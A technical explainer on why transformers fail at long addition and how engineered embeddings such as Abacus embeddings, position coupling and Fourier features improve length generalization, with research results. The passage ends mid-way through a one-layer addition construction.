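# Engineered number embeddings for transformer arithmetic: Fourier features and digit positions

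## How a transformer reads numbers, and why long addition fails

Engineered number embeddings are input vectors designed to give a transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models, the structure of numbers directly so that it doesn't have to infer it from examples. Researchers design them because a small transformer trained only on addition usually fails on numbers a digit or two longer than those in its training examples. Large commercial models have a related problem. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested several of them on 44 kinds of number task, first at ordinary lengths and then on longer numbers. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% to 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3 with extended reasoning fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but it used about 21 times as many tokens per request as it did with minimal reasoning. These scores combine many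 tasks, so they don't measure addition alone.

Length generalization means solving problems with more digits than any in training, such as 20-digit sums after training on 10-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. This measure is strict for long sums, because a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, gets a 100-digit answer right only about 90% of the time.

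### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A transformer reads a number as one or more tokens, the units of text it takes in and writes out, rather than as a quantity. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an embedding, a long vector learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the network computes a query vector, takes its dot product with a key vector from that token and each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which it adds to the current token's vector. The final layer outputs a probability for each possible next token. The model writes its answer one token at a time, left to right, adding each token to the input before predicting the next.

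Where a tokenizer splits a number matters a lot. If spaces are ignored, a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token, as those of PaLM and the first two Llama generations did, splits 653 + 49 = 702 into ten tokens: 6, 5, 3, +, 4, 9, =, 7, 0, 2. A tokenizer that groups up to three digits, like the one in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, produces five: 653, +, 49, =, 702. GPT-3's tokenizer had no rule for numbers. It merged strings that were common in its data, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not.

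Grouping digits into tokens makes sequences shorter but can hide place value. Tokenizers usually group from the left, so 653 is one token while 1653 becomes 165 and 3. The units digit is the third digit of a token in 653 but a whole token in 1653. *IGC* (2025), which attaches a calculator module to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, notes that with that model's tokenizer, which token holds the digit at a given position from the right depends on the length of the whole number, and that this is harder to learn than a local rule.

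Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much the default left-to-right grouping hurts addition by putting commas into the numbers, which forces the groups to run from the right (8,302,080 where the default gives 830, 208 and 0). On sums of 7- to 9-digit numbers, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well, so familiarity with comma-separated numbers was not the cause. When the answer was longer than both inputs, GPT-3.5 scored 8.25% under the default grouping, and in nearly all its failures it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, where the second token begins. Both models date from March 2023, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4, the larger one. Most laboratory work on addition avoids the issue by giving each digit its own token.

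### Three jobs in one sum

Column addition involves three tasks: matching digits of the same significance (place value), adding them, and carrying. In 653 + 49, the units are 3 and 9, the tens are 5 and 4, and the 6 has no partner. The units add to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens then add to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds add to 6 + 1 = 7, which gives 702.

Adding the digits is easy for a neural network, because two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 make only 200 possible inputs, and a short training run covers them all. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that the main difficulty is finding which digits to add, and their error analysis supports this. They trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and found that a common mistake on 11-digit sums was to add digits next to the correct ones.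 When they rewrote the problems so that matching digits were side by side, the misalignment moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. Mistakes were also about as frequent in positions without a carry as in positions with one.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, start from the same hypothesis, that lining up the digits is harder for the model than adding them. Carries can still cause problems in some settings, though. When the model had to write the highest digit first, performance declined beyond 60 digits even with the best position scheme that Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried, and they suspect that long chains of carries are the cause.

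### Why position embeddings struggle with varying lengths

The embedding of the digit 5 is the same vector wherever it appears, so the model needs another signal to distinguish the 5 in 653 from the 5 in 536. The original solution, the absolute position embedding, gives each token a position ID, counting 1, 2, 3 and so on through the sequence. Each ID selects a vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding.

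In 653 + 49 = 702, with one token per digit, the three units digits are at positions 3, 6 and 10. In 1653 + 49 = 1702 they are at 4, 7 and 12, and position 3 now holds a tens digit. A rule such as "combine position 3 with position 6" therefore works for only one pair of lengths. A model can learn a separate rule for each pair of lengths in its training set, but those rules don't carry over to new pairs. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that models with absolute positions can work at the trained lengths but get significantly worse on longer numbers. Also, if the position vectors are learned, those beyond the longest training sequence are never trained.

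Relative schemes use the distance between two tokens instead of their position IDs. This helps a little because, in a sum of two n-digit numbers, each digit of the first is n + 1 tokens before its partner in the second, whatever the column. But that distance grows with n. Training on sums of up to 10 digits covers distances between partners only up to 11, while matching digits in a 20-digit sum are 21 tokens apart.

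Three treatments of position come up again and again in arithmetic experiments:

- RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them. Many current language models use it.
- NoPE means no position embedding. The model can still recover some order, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens: an even spread of attention over t tokens gives each a share of 1/t, and that share reveals the position.
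- FIRE, which *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) introduced, adds a learned bias to each attention score.

For a query at position i and a key at position j, the FIRE bias is f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1), f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned parameters. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any sequence length because i − j never exceeds i, so f never receives an input outside its training range.

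Researchers have disagreed about which of these is best. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five schemes on ten tasks, mostly training up to length 20 and testing up to 40. NoPE did best overall, while RoPE did about as poorly as absolute positions. Zhou, Alon and colleagues later found FIRE clearly better than NoPE on addition. Part of the conflict comes from differences in set-up, since the comparison changes when every position vector appears in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) finds absolute positions more powerful than NoPE, and points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their absolute-position models only on the early part of the position range.

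### A number as a point on a circle

Besides the digit positions discussed so far, an engineer can also encode the number's value, which is usually pictured as a point on a circle.

A Fourier feature represents a number x as a point on the unit circle, with coordinates (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)). One full turn stands for T units, and T is called the period. With period 10, the number 47 goes round four times and stops at 0.7 of a turn, at about (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 7, 17 and 1,007 stop at the same point, because the position depends only on the residue, the remainder after division by 10 (written 47 mod 10 = 7). With period 100, 47 stops at 0.47 of a turn, at about (−0.98, 0.19).

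Adding a number rotates the point on each circle. Adding 9 to 47 moves the period-10 point forward by 0.9 of a turn, from 0.7 to 1.6, which is the same position as 0.6, and 47 + 9 does end in 6. The carry doesn't show on that circle, but it does on the period-100 circle, where 0.47 + 0.09 = 0.56. Although the period-100 circle holds both digits, the period-10 circle is still useful because the last digit is far easier to read from it. The points for 47 and 48 are a tenth of a turn apart at period 10, but only a hundredth of a turn apart at period 100. This difference in spacing is much larger for longer numbers, which need circles with longer periods to hold all their digits.

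Some engineered embeddings encode a digit's position, and others encode a number's value. Among the position methods, Abacus embeddings number each digit from the start of its number, and position coupling gives matching digits the same label. FoNE, a value method, encodes a whole number as points on circles. The position methods grew out of several years of attempts to solve the digit alignment problem by rewriting the training text.

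### Rewriting the text: 2021 to early 2024

*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) trained small transformers from scratch on sums of 2 to 9 digits and found that those using the original position encoding failed to learn addition effectively. Much of the later work kept the architecture the same and changed how the problem was written.

| Format | How 653 + 49 = 702 appears | Tokens, one per character |
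|---|---|---|
| Plain | 653+49=702 | 10 |
| Reversed answer | 653+49=207 | 10 |
| Zero-padded | 653+049=0702 | 12 |
| Index hints, with padding | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 | 26 |

The reversed format writes some or all numbers with the units digit first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains why this helps. A model that writes the highest digit first needs every input digit before it can start, because a change in the last column can alter the first digit of the answer. For example, 653 + 346 is 999, but 653 + 347 is 1000. A model that starts with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. In the paper's tests on numbers of up to three digits, the accuracy of a network with 10.6 million parameters levelled off at slightly over 85% with answers in the usual order, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it jumped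 to nearly 100% after about 2,500 examples.

Zero-padding adds leading zeros to the shorter number so that both inputs have the same length. This makes the answer's length predictable and leaves the model with fewer combinations of lengths to handle.

Neither change produced length generalization in these experiments. A model that Lee and colleagues trained on plain sums of up to 7 digits could not add 8-digit numbers. Another, trained on reversed sums of 1-digit and 3-digit numbers, could not add 2-digit numbers. The second failure is stronger evidence that the network had learned particular lengths rather than a general procedure, because 2 lies between the trained lengths. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) tried to break the dependence on fixed positions by randomly inserting a space between characters with probability 0.3. According to Zhou, Alon and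 colleagues, this extended generalization by one digit, from 10 to 11.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2024 paper, went further with index hints in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They had noticed that transformers can handle longer inputs on some tasks. For example, a transformer that learned to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers could count through 100 almost perfectly. They conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short program, in a small language that mirrors a transformer's operations, solves the task at every length. For addition, they put a marker before each digit, using the same marker for the same place value. To produce the digit after marker c, attention only has to find the earlier c's and retrieve the digits that follow them, so the model no longer needs to work out a position.

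Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position Coupling* that the markers double the length of the sequence, which can require up to four times the training time and memory, and that the model must also write the markers in its answer.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues then combined FIRE, the reversed format and index hints with randomized positions, meaning that training draws position IDs from a range wider than any test will need. The network had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs scored above 98% on 100-digit sums, 2.5 times the trained length, whereas earlier work had reached between 1.0 and 1.5 times. Without index hints, no position scheme generalized, and FIRE and NoPE did poorly even on 40-digit sums. Long training examples also mattered, since models trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits reached only 10, 25 and 45 digits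 respectively.

That result comes from the best of ten runs, which shared the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish and colleagues report that results across random seeds ranged from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% at 90 digits. Changing the order of the training data also caused large swings in accuracy. A run's performance at trained lengths did not predict whether it would generalize, so the only way to find a good run was to test it on long sums, which is also what the headline figure measures.

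Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made success only slightly more likely. A model of 268 million parameters did worse with FIRE than the 25-million one, and a model of 5 million still reached 80% on 100-digit sums. When the best runs failed, they mostly got a single digit wrong. The result was the record for only a few months in 2024, until embeddings that carry digit alignment directly beat it. The variation between runs still lacks a full explanation, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) described it as unclear which mechanisms make length generalization succeed on one problem and fail on another.

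## Abacus embeddings, which number each digit from the start of its number

Index hints put each digit's place value into the text, which doubled the length of the sequence. Abacus embeddings, introduced by McLeish and colleagues, instead add a vector for place value to each digit's own vector, so 653 + 49 = 702 still takes ten tokens. Models trained this way on sums of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers, and some could add 120-digit ones.

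### Numbering the digits

The method requires each number to be written with its digits reversed, so the example becomes 356+94=207. It then counts the digits, restarting at 1 for each number, and assigns 0 to the plus and equals signs. Each count is a position ID that selects a learned vector, which the model adds to the digit's embedding.

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
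| Abacus position ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Absolute position ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The three units digits (3, 9 and 2) have ID 1, and the three tens digits (5, 4 and 0) have ID 2. If 653 becomes 1653, the new digit gets ID 4 and the other digits keep theirs.

These IDs make a simple procedure possible. Suppose the model has just written the 0 in the tens place, which has ID 2, and must now produce the hundreds digit. It has to find the input digits with ID 3, here only the 6, and determine whether to add a carry. The tens column alone provides enough information to do this. Its input digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, but the answer digit is 0, so the units must have carried a 1. The tens therefore total 10, and 1 carries to the hundreds. Each new digit depends on only two neighbouring columns, however long the numbers are. McLeish and colleagues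 showed that their models are as accurate as one would expect if they used something like this procedure, but did not establish that they do.

### The random start

Like learned absolute position embeddings, Abacus vectors are untrained for positions beyond the lengths in the training data. For example, sums of 20-digit numbers use only position IDs 1 to 21, since the answer can be one digit longer, so training on them leaves the vectors for higher IDs untrained.

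McLeish and colleagues deal with this by starting the count at a random number β, which they draw evenly from 1 to k, with k = 100 by default. If β is 41, the IDs in the example become 41, 42, 43, 0, 41, 42, 0, 41, 42, 43. All numbers in a training batch share the same β, so matching digits still have matching IDs. The random start lets short examples train the vectors that long numbers will need. During testing, β is always 1.

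The idea comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. For each batch, they picked a random set of positions between 1 and some large L and assigned them in ascending order, so a three-token sequence might get 12, 305 and 1,871. They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens with L = 2,048 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.0 percentage points across 15 tasks. But on binary addition, the best randomized model got only 64.5%, compared with 54.3% for the best model without randomization and 50% for guessing. Random positions solve the problem of untrained positions, but they don't line up digits of the same place value. Abacus does both, and its consecutive IDs keep neighbouring columns one apart.

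The random start extends the range of trained IDs but doesn't remove its upper limit. With k = 100 and 20-digit inputs, the highest ID an input digit can receive is 100 + 19 = 119, and a 21-digit answer can reach 120. Longer numbers use IDs whose vectors were never trained. When McLeish and colleagues set k to 25, 50, 75 and 100, the length that models could handle grew with k, as expected. With k = 101, the trained range reaches 121, just enough for 120-digit inputs with a 121-digit answer. Five models with this setting all scored 95% or more on 120-digit sums.

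With k raised further, to as much as 175, and longer training examples, the models reached at most 6.8 times their training length, or 204 digits after training on 30. They struggled with the highest IDs, which are rare in training. In the run with k = 175 and inputs of up to 40 digits, an input digit receives ID 214 only if β is 175 and the number has all 40 digits, whereas 40 values of β can produce an ID in the middle of the range. McLeish and colleagues expect longer training to fix this, but they kept to their limit of one day per run. Even then, researchers must choose the maximum length before training starts. Ruoss and colleagues name the same limitation for their own method, and warn that setting L far above the lengths in use would leave most positions with too little training.

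### Accuracy on long sums

The standard model had 16 layers and about 122 million parameters with Abacus and input injection (explained below). Each character was one token. The team trained the model from scratch on 20 million sums for a day, using a single Nvidia RTX A4000, a modest graphics card. Every pair of input lengths up to 20 digits was equally common in the data, and the numbers were not zero-padded. Only mistakes in the answer counted towards the training loss. All the models did worse for the same amount of computing when the team also trained them to predict the digits of the question.

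For the main test, the team generated 100 sums for each pair of lengths up to 100 digits and counted only exact matches. They also tested pairs of equally long numbers with 101 to 159 digits. The main results are means over three training runs, whereas Zhou, Alon and colleagues had reported the best of ten. This makes the Abacus figures more trustworthy, because one failed run in three would sharply lower the mean.

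A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9% on sums longer than its training examples but within 100 digits. Two changes to the architecture raised this to 99.1%. For comparison, McLeish and colleagues trained models with index hints and randomized FIRE on 20-digit sums. Their results were similar to those of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, whose models reached only about 25 digits when trained on sums of that length.

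Models trained on sums of up to 40 digits did better beyond 100 digits than those trained on up to 10 or 20. With k fixed at 100, longer examples also train higher position IDs, which explains part of the gain without the model learning addition any better.

### What the embedding adds and what the architecture adds

The first architectural change, input injection, adds the original embeddings to the input of every layer, so that later layers have direct access to the digits and their IDs. The second is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. An "8 × 2" model runs its eight layers twice. It does as many steps as a 16-layer model but has 64 million parameters instead of 122 million.

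Together, the two changes cut the error by 87%, from 7.1% to 0.9%. McLeish and colleagues report that input injection can halve the error of the Abacus baseline, and that the 8 × 2 model had half the error of a 16-layer model with injection. Halving 7.1% twice would leave about 1.8%, so these figures must be rough, but both changes clearly reduce the error.

The embedding still makes a larger difference than the architecture. Abacus outperformed FIRE and NoPE in every tested split of the 16 steps between distinct layers and repeats. The architecture mostly removes errors that remain after the embedding has aligned the digits.

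The cleanest evidence comes from a task that requires only alignment, with no arithmetic. The model receives two strings of binary digits, one all zeros and the other, usually shorter, with a single 1. It has to write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place, so 001 and 00000 give 00100. After training on strings of up to 20 digits, models with Abacus generalized further than those with FIRE or NoPE in all three architectures. Accuracy was lower than on addition, mainly because the models could align the digits but miscounted long runs of identical digits, writing one zero too many or too few.

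Looping also helps without Abacus. Among models trained with FIRE or NoPE on sums of up to 40 digits, the best on longer sums was a single layer run 16 times, with about a tenth of the parameters of the others. Its training also used progressive loss, which combines the error after all the passes with the error after a random smaller number of them. On one 100-digit sum, the predictions of such a one-layer model improved from pass to pass and then stayed the same. But with Abacus, the best 16-step model was the 8 × 2 one, and a 32-step looped model did better still.

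Looping alone doesn't produce generalization. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) tested a looped transformer with learned positions on arithmetic expressions inside nested brackets. After training on one and two levels of nesting, it scored 100% at two levels and 10% at three, which is no better than guessing. Nesting depth is a different kind of length from digit count, so this doesn't contradict the addition results, but it suggests that looped models still need the right position information. McLeish and colleagues used the same number of passes in training and testing, whereas *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes more flexible looped designs, including one in which the number of passes grows with input length.

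### Subtraction, multiplication and sorting

Subtraction needs the same alignment as addition. When the team trained 8 × 2 models on an even mix of the two, with the same settings as before, the models generalized to much longer numbers on both.

For multiplication, which is harder, McLeish and colleagues trained for a day on eight graphics cards instead of one, and tested only looped models, whose four layers ran four times. Within the training range of up to 15 digits per number, Abacus models were almost perfect. FIRE models performed poorly on the longest problems in that range, but adding Abacus embeddings improved them.

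There is much less evidence for longer multiplications. McLeish and colleagues list multiplication among the tasks where they show length generalization, but they report no accuracy beyond 15 digits. In their closing discussion, they credit Abacus only with gains inside the training range. They note that the product can be as long as both inputs combined and that its digits depend on inputs further away.

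The numbering may also make multiplication harder. When two numbers are added, the digits that belong together have the same ID. When they are multiplied, if the count starts at 1, the digits with IDs i and j contribute to the answer digit with ID i + j − 1, so most answer digits combine products from many pairs. If the count starts at β, the product goes to ID i + j − β instead. A random start therefore changes the rule for multiplication from batch to batch, though not the rule for addition, and the model also has to work out β.

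The sorting results are more mixed. Each problem is a list of reversed numbers, each labeled with a letter, and the answer is the labels in ascending order of the numbers. The models trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and were then tested on longer numbers, longer lists, or both. The table shows exact-match accuracy for standard eight-layer transformers.

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus and FIRE |
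|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 digits, lists of up to 10 | 55.32% | 68.63% | 67.28% |
| Up to 10 digits, lists of up to 30 | 21.35% | 9.67% | 21.11% |
| Both up to 20 | 14.65% | 9.78% | 16.91% |
| Both up to 30 | 3.73% | 2.65% | 4.48% |

Abacus embeddings perform better than the alternatives when the numbers get longer, but much worse when the list gets longer. This fits the design, because the IDs restart at every number and so don't show which number a digit belongs to. A digit in the third item of a list gets the same ID as the digit in the same position in the twentieth. FIRE, which uses distances across the whole sequence, can help distinguish the items, and combining the two methods keeps most of the advantages of each. But even the combination gets fewer than one list in twenty right when number length and list length both reach 30.

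The architectural changes that improved addition didn't help with full sorting. With Abacus and FIRE together, and both dimensions at up to 30, the standard transformer scored 4.48%, compared with 3.84% with input injection and 2.60% with looping. The ranking reversed when the team counted only whether the model had found the smallest number, with the standard transformer at 49.73%, input injection at 60.09% and looping at 68.51%.

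*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) feeds transformers long sequences of integers in base 256, least significant digit first, so 3,214,748,365 becomes the four tokens 205, 42, 157 and 191. Each token receives two learned vectors, one for the digit's place in its number, as in Abacus, and one for the number's place in the sequence. The second vector would distinguish the third item in a list from the twentieth, but it again needs training for every list position that a test will use.

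Transformers with position embeddings can sort lists longer than those they were trained on if training covers the longer range of positions. A fixed numbering fails beyond its trained range, but Ruoss and colleagues raised accuracy on bucket sort at unseen lengths from 30.1% to 100% by randomizing ordinary absolute positions. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trains models without position embeddings to sort lists in which each number is a single token, and describes leaving positions out as necessary for length generalization on such tasks. The bucket sort result shows that this is too strong as a general claim.

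### Why ordinary text is a problem

Counting from the start of a number gives place value only when the units digit comes first. In the usual digit order, the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 would both get ID 1, although the 6 stands for hundreds and the 4 for tens. Digits with the same ID would have the same place value only if their numbers had the same length.

Counting from the right instead would fix this for the input, which the model receives complete. It wouldn't work for the answer, because the model generates one token at a time and the number of digits still to come isn't available when it generates the first. Even if it were, the problem with carries that Lee and colleagues described would remain.

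McLeish and colleagues suggest reversing every number in the model's input and output, which a simple text-matching rule can do. They also assume one token per digit, but Llama 3.1 8B, the model in *IGC*, uses three-digit tokens. Counting its tokens would number the groups of digits instead of the individual digits. Reversing the number first would make the groups start from the units, but the model would still have to learn the 1,000 possible three-digit groups as if they were digits.

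Abacus only labels digits, so a general language model would also need another position scheme for its words. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus works alongside both RoPE and FIRE, and that each combination correctly added longer numbers than RoPE or FIRE alone. But these models did only arithmetic, and the team names the lack of natural language tests as the main limitation of the work. Their results therefore leave open whether the reversed numbers would interfere with anything else a language model has to learn.

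Abacus-style positions also helped in a later, small test on a pretrained model, but far less than in the earlier jump from 20 digits to 100. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, added them to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, and trained it further on sums of up to 20 digits. The model scored 91.80% within that range, 72.85% on sums with 21 or 22 digits and 34.20% on sums with 23 or 24. Without the added positions, it scored 76.12% within the range and zero beyond it. Their arithmetic runs typically used 50,000 examples, against 20 million for McLeish and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining, the smaller data set or something else explains the smaller gain.

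Variety in the training examples also seems to matter. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained very small models on sums of two-digit numbers, then tested them on the same sums written in a three-digit layout. With absolute positions, exact-match accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08%. Two position schemes that encode the structure of the sum, one of them based on digit significance, raised the share of correct tokens from 20.1% to 33.2% and 35.7%, but almost no complete answers were right. Training on both layouts raised exact-match accuracy to 44.26%. Abacus models were trained on every combination of lengths up to 20 digits, so some of their success may come from that variety rather than from the embedding.

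### Random positions without a maximum length

Abacus has a fixed maximum position because its table holds one vector for each whole number up to a limit. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) avoids such a limit by using positions that needn't be whole numbers.

In training, the method draws one random value between 0 and 1 for each token, sorts the values and multiplies them by 1,000. In testing, it spaces the positions evenly over the same range, giving token i the position 1,000 × (2i − 1) / (2m), where m is the greater of the training and test lengths. With 20 training tokens, positions are about 48 apart on average, but the gaps vary widely. With 40 test tokens, positions are 25 apart, a gap that random sampling often produced in training. Longer inputs have smaller gaps, but their positions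 stay within the same range.

Test positions must follow the same distribution as training positions. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training positions from a bell curve but left the test positions evenly spaced, accuracy on longer inputs in a copying task fell from 83.7% to zero. Spacing the test positions according to the same bell curve brought accuracy back to 81.9%.

With the standard method and sinusoidal positions (a formula that turns any position into a set of sine and cosine values), models copied sequences of twice the training length with about 80% accuracy. With NoPE, accuracy was only about 20% at one and a half times the training length. In language models of around 100 million parameters, the method also raised average accuracy on seven commonsense reasoning tests from 34.47% to 35.78% for inputs longer than the training window.

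Addition was one of Random Float Sampling's weaker tasks. A rival method, which squeezes the positions of a long input into the trained range, did slightly better. In one example, the correct answer was 60187731155, and the model got the first eight digits right before writing a string of fives. Random Float Sampling doesn't help the model match digits, and Shimizu and colleagues did not combine it with Abacus. The two can't be combined directly, because Abacus uses a table with entries for whole-number positions such as 37 and 38, but none for 37.4. A combination would need to compute the place-value vectors from a formula.

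Another approach keeps whole-number positions but gradually widens their range during training. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) applies it to language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using YaRN, a way of stretching RoPE to longer texts. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, with random positions drawn from the widening range. On questions that required combining three facts from a text of 128,000 tokens, the model scored 83.9%, against 67.2% for YaRN training with ordinary positions. On a second benchmark, using the full range from the start lowered average accuracy on longer texts from 72.7% to 66.5%. They did not test arithmetic, but the method addresses a problem that Abacus also has. McLeish and colleagues used the whole range of starting values from the start of training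 and found the highest IDs the hardest to train.

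## Position coupling, which gives matching digits the same label

Abacus embeddings number each digit from the start of its number, so they line up digits of the same place value only if every number is written in reverse. In position coupling, which Cho and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, the designer decides which tokens correspond and gives them the same position ID. One-layer transformers trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers.

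### The coupling rule

The designer divides the sequence into groups of neighbouring tokens so that tokens in one group correspond naturally to tokens in the others. Tokens within a group get consecutive position IDs, and corresponding tokens in different groups get the same ID. As with Abacus, the numbering starts at a random value in training and a fixed value in testing.

For addition, Cho and colleagues pad the shorter number with zeros and reverse only the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=2070. The answer always has one more digit than the padded inputs, to leave room for a final carry. They split the sequence into three groups: the first number and the plus sign, the second number, and the equals sign and the answer. If the numbering starts at 6, the IDs are as follows.

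| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ID | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The units digits (3, 9 and 2) have ID 8, the tens digits (5, 4 and 0) have ID 7, and the hundreds digits (6, 0 and 7) have ID 6. Both signs get 9 because each stands next to a units digit in its group. The final 0 is the thousands digit of the answer. No input digit has the same place value, so it gets the next ID down, which is 5. If the plus sign belonged to the second number's group, it would also get 5, the same ID as the thousands digit, although the two are unrelated.

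Abacus reverses both the question and the answer and doesn't pad. Position coupling keeps the question in its usual digit order and needs padding because its IDs count from the highest digit, so the units digits match only if both numbers have the same length. Abacus also gives every sign the ID 0, while position coupling gives the equals sign an ID one step from that of the units digits. Each answer digit's ID is also one step from that of the next column, so the model can use the same rule to find every column.

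As with Abacus, the size of the ID table limits how long the numbers can be. Adding two n-digit numbers uses n + 2 IDs, so a table of 202 IDs allows numbers of up to 200 digits.

### Results on long sums

The main experiments used transformers with one layer and four attention heads, which are separate attention computations run in parallel. Cho and colleagues trained each model on a million sums, which took at most ten hours on one graphics card. They ran each setting eight times, combining two random seeds for the data with four for the model. They counted a length as reached if the median exact-match accuracy was above 95%.

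| Longest sums in training | Longest sums reached |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (the limit of the ID table) |

Zhou, Alon and colleagues had reached only 45 digits with index hints and FIRE after training on up to 30. Their result came from their best run, whereas the position coupling figures are medians, so position coupling improved reliability as well as length.

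From each run, Cho and colleagues kept the version of the model with the lowest validation loss on 200-digit sums. The models never trained on sums that long, but using them to choose which version to test makes the results slightly less impressive.

In a separate experiment with a larger ID table, a one-layer model trained on sums of up to 160 digits did well on sums of up to 500. Training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough for that length. That is about three times the 160-digit training length, compared with nearly seven times in the main experiments, although the test stopped at 500 digits.

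The comparison methods did much worse. Neither NoPE nor ordinary absolute positions with a random start generalized well. The random start also trains the vectors for high IDs, so having trained vectors can't fully explain the success of position coupling. Models with index hints reached no more than 50 digits and failed completely from 70. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints because the original code was unavailable. They combined the hints with absolute positions or NoPE rather than FIRE, so they didn't directly test the strongest earlier recipe.

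Cho and colleagues also combined coupling with RoPE by rotating the attention vectors according to the coupled IDs. They multiplied the rotation angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 during training so that training included large angles. A 12-layer model trained on up to 40 digits generalized to 100, whereas ordinary RoPE failed as soon as the sums were longer than those in training.

### Format and depth

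The best way to write the problem depended on the size of the model. The one-layer model was almost perfect when the numbers were zero-padded and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. Padding without reversal still helped it with longer sums, but its accuracy dropped slightly even at lengths seen in training.

A model with six layers and eight heads did better than the small one when the numbers were neither padded nor reversed. Cho and colleagues suggest that these formats require a more complicated procedure, which a larger network can learn more easily. But padding and reversal together made the larger model slightly worse.

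Depth showed a similar pattern. With training on up to 30 digits, models with one to five layers performed about equally well on long sums, while six-layer models did slightly worse. The best six-layer runs were still nearly perfect up to 200 digits, so the extra layer only made success less reliable. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks are more likely to learn a shortcut that works only at trained lengths. This is plausible but untested, and Abacus models generalized well with 16 layers.

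### How one layer can add

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with two heads is enough. If each token's vector has d dimensions, with d at least 21, there are weights that correctly add any two numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 37 dimensions the limit is 1,022 digits, and with 57 it is 1,048,574. Every two extra dimensions roughly double it, so the length grows exponentially with the size of the vector. The proof writes out the weights explicitly, for a transformer without the usual normalization layers.

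In this construction, 17 dimensions store the digit and intermediate results. The rest store two binary codes written in 1s and −1s, one for the token's own ID and one for the next ID up. If a code has P entries, its dot product with itself is P, and its dot product with any other code is at most P − 2. Multiplying these dot products by a large number M therefore makes attention fall almost entirely on exact matches.

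Suppose the model has written the 2 and the 0 of 2070 and must now produce the 7. The current token is the 0 in the tens place, which has position ID 7.

One head finds the digits of the next column by comparing the current token's own code with the "next ID up" code of every earlier token. Here it matches the two tokens with ID 6, the 6 and 0 in the hundreds column, which add up to 6.

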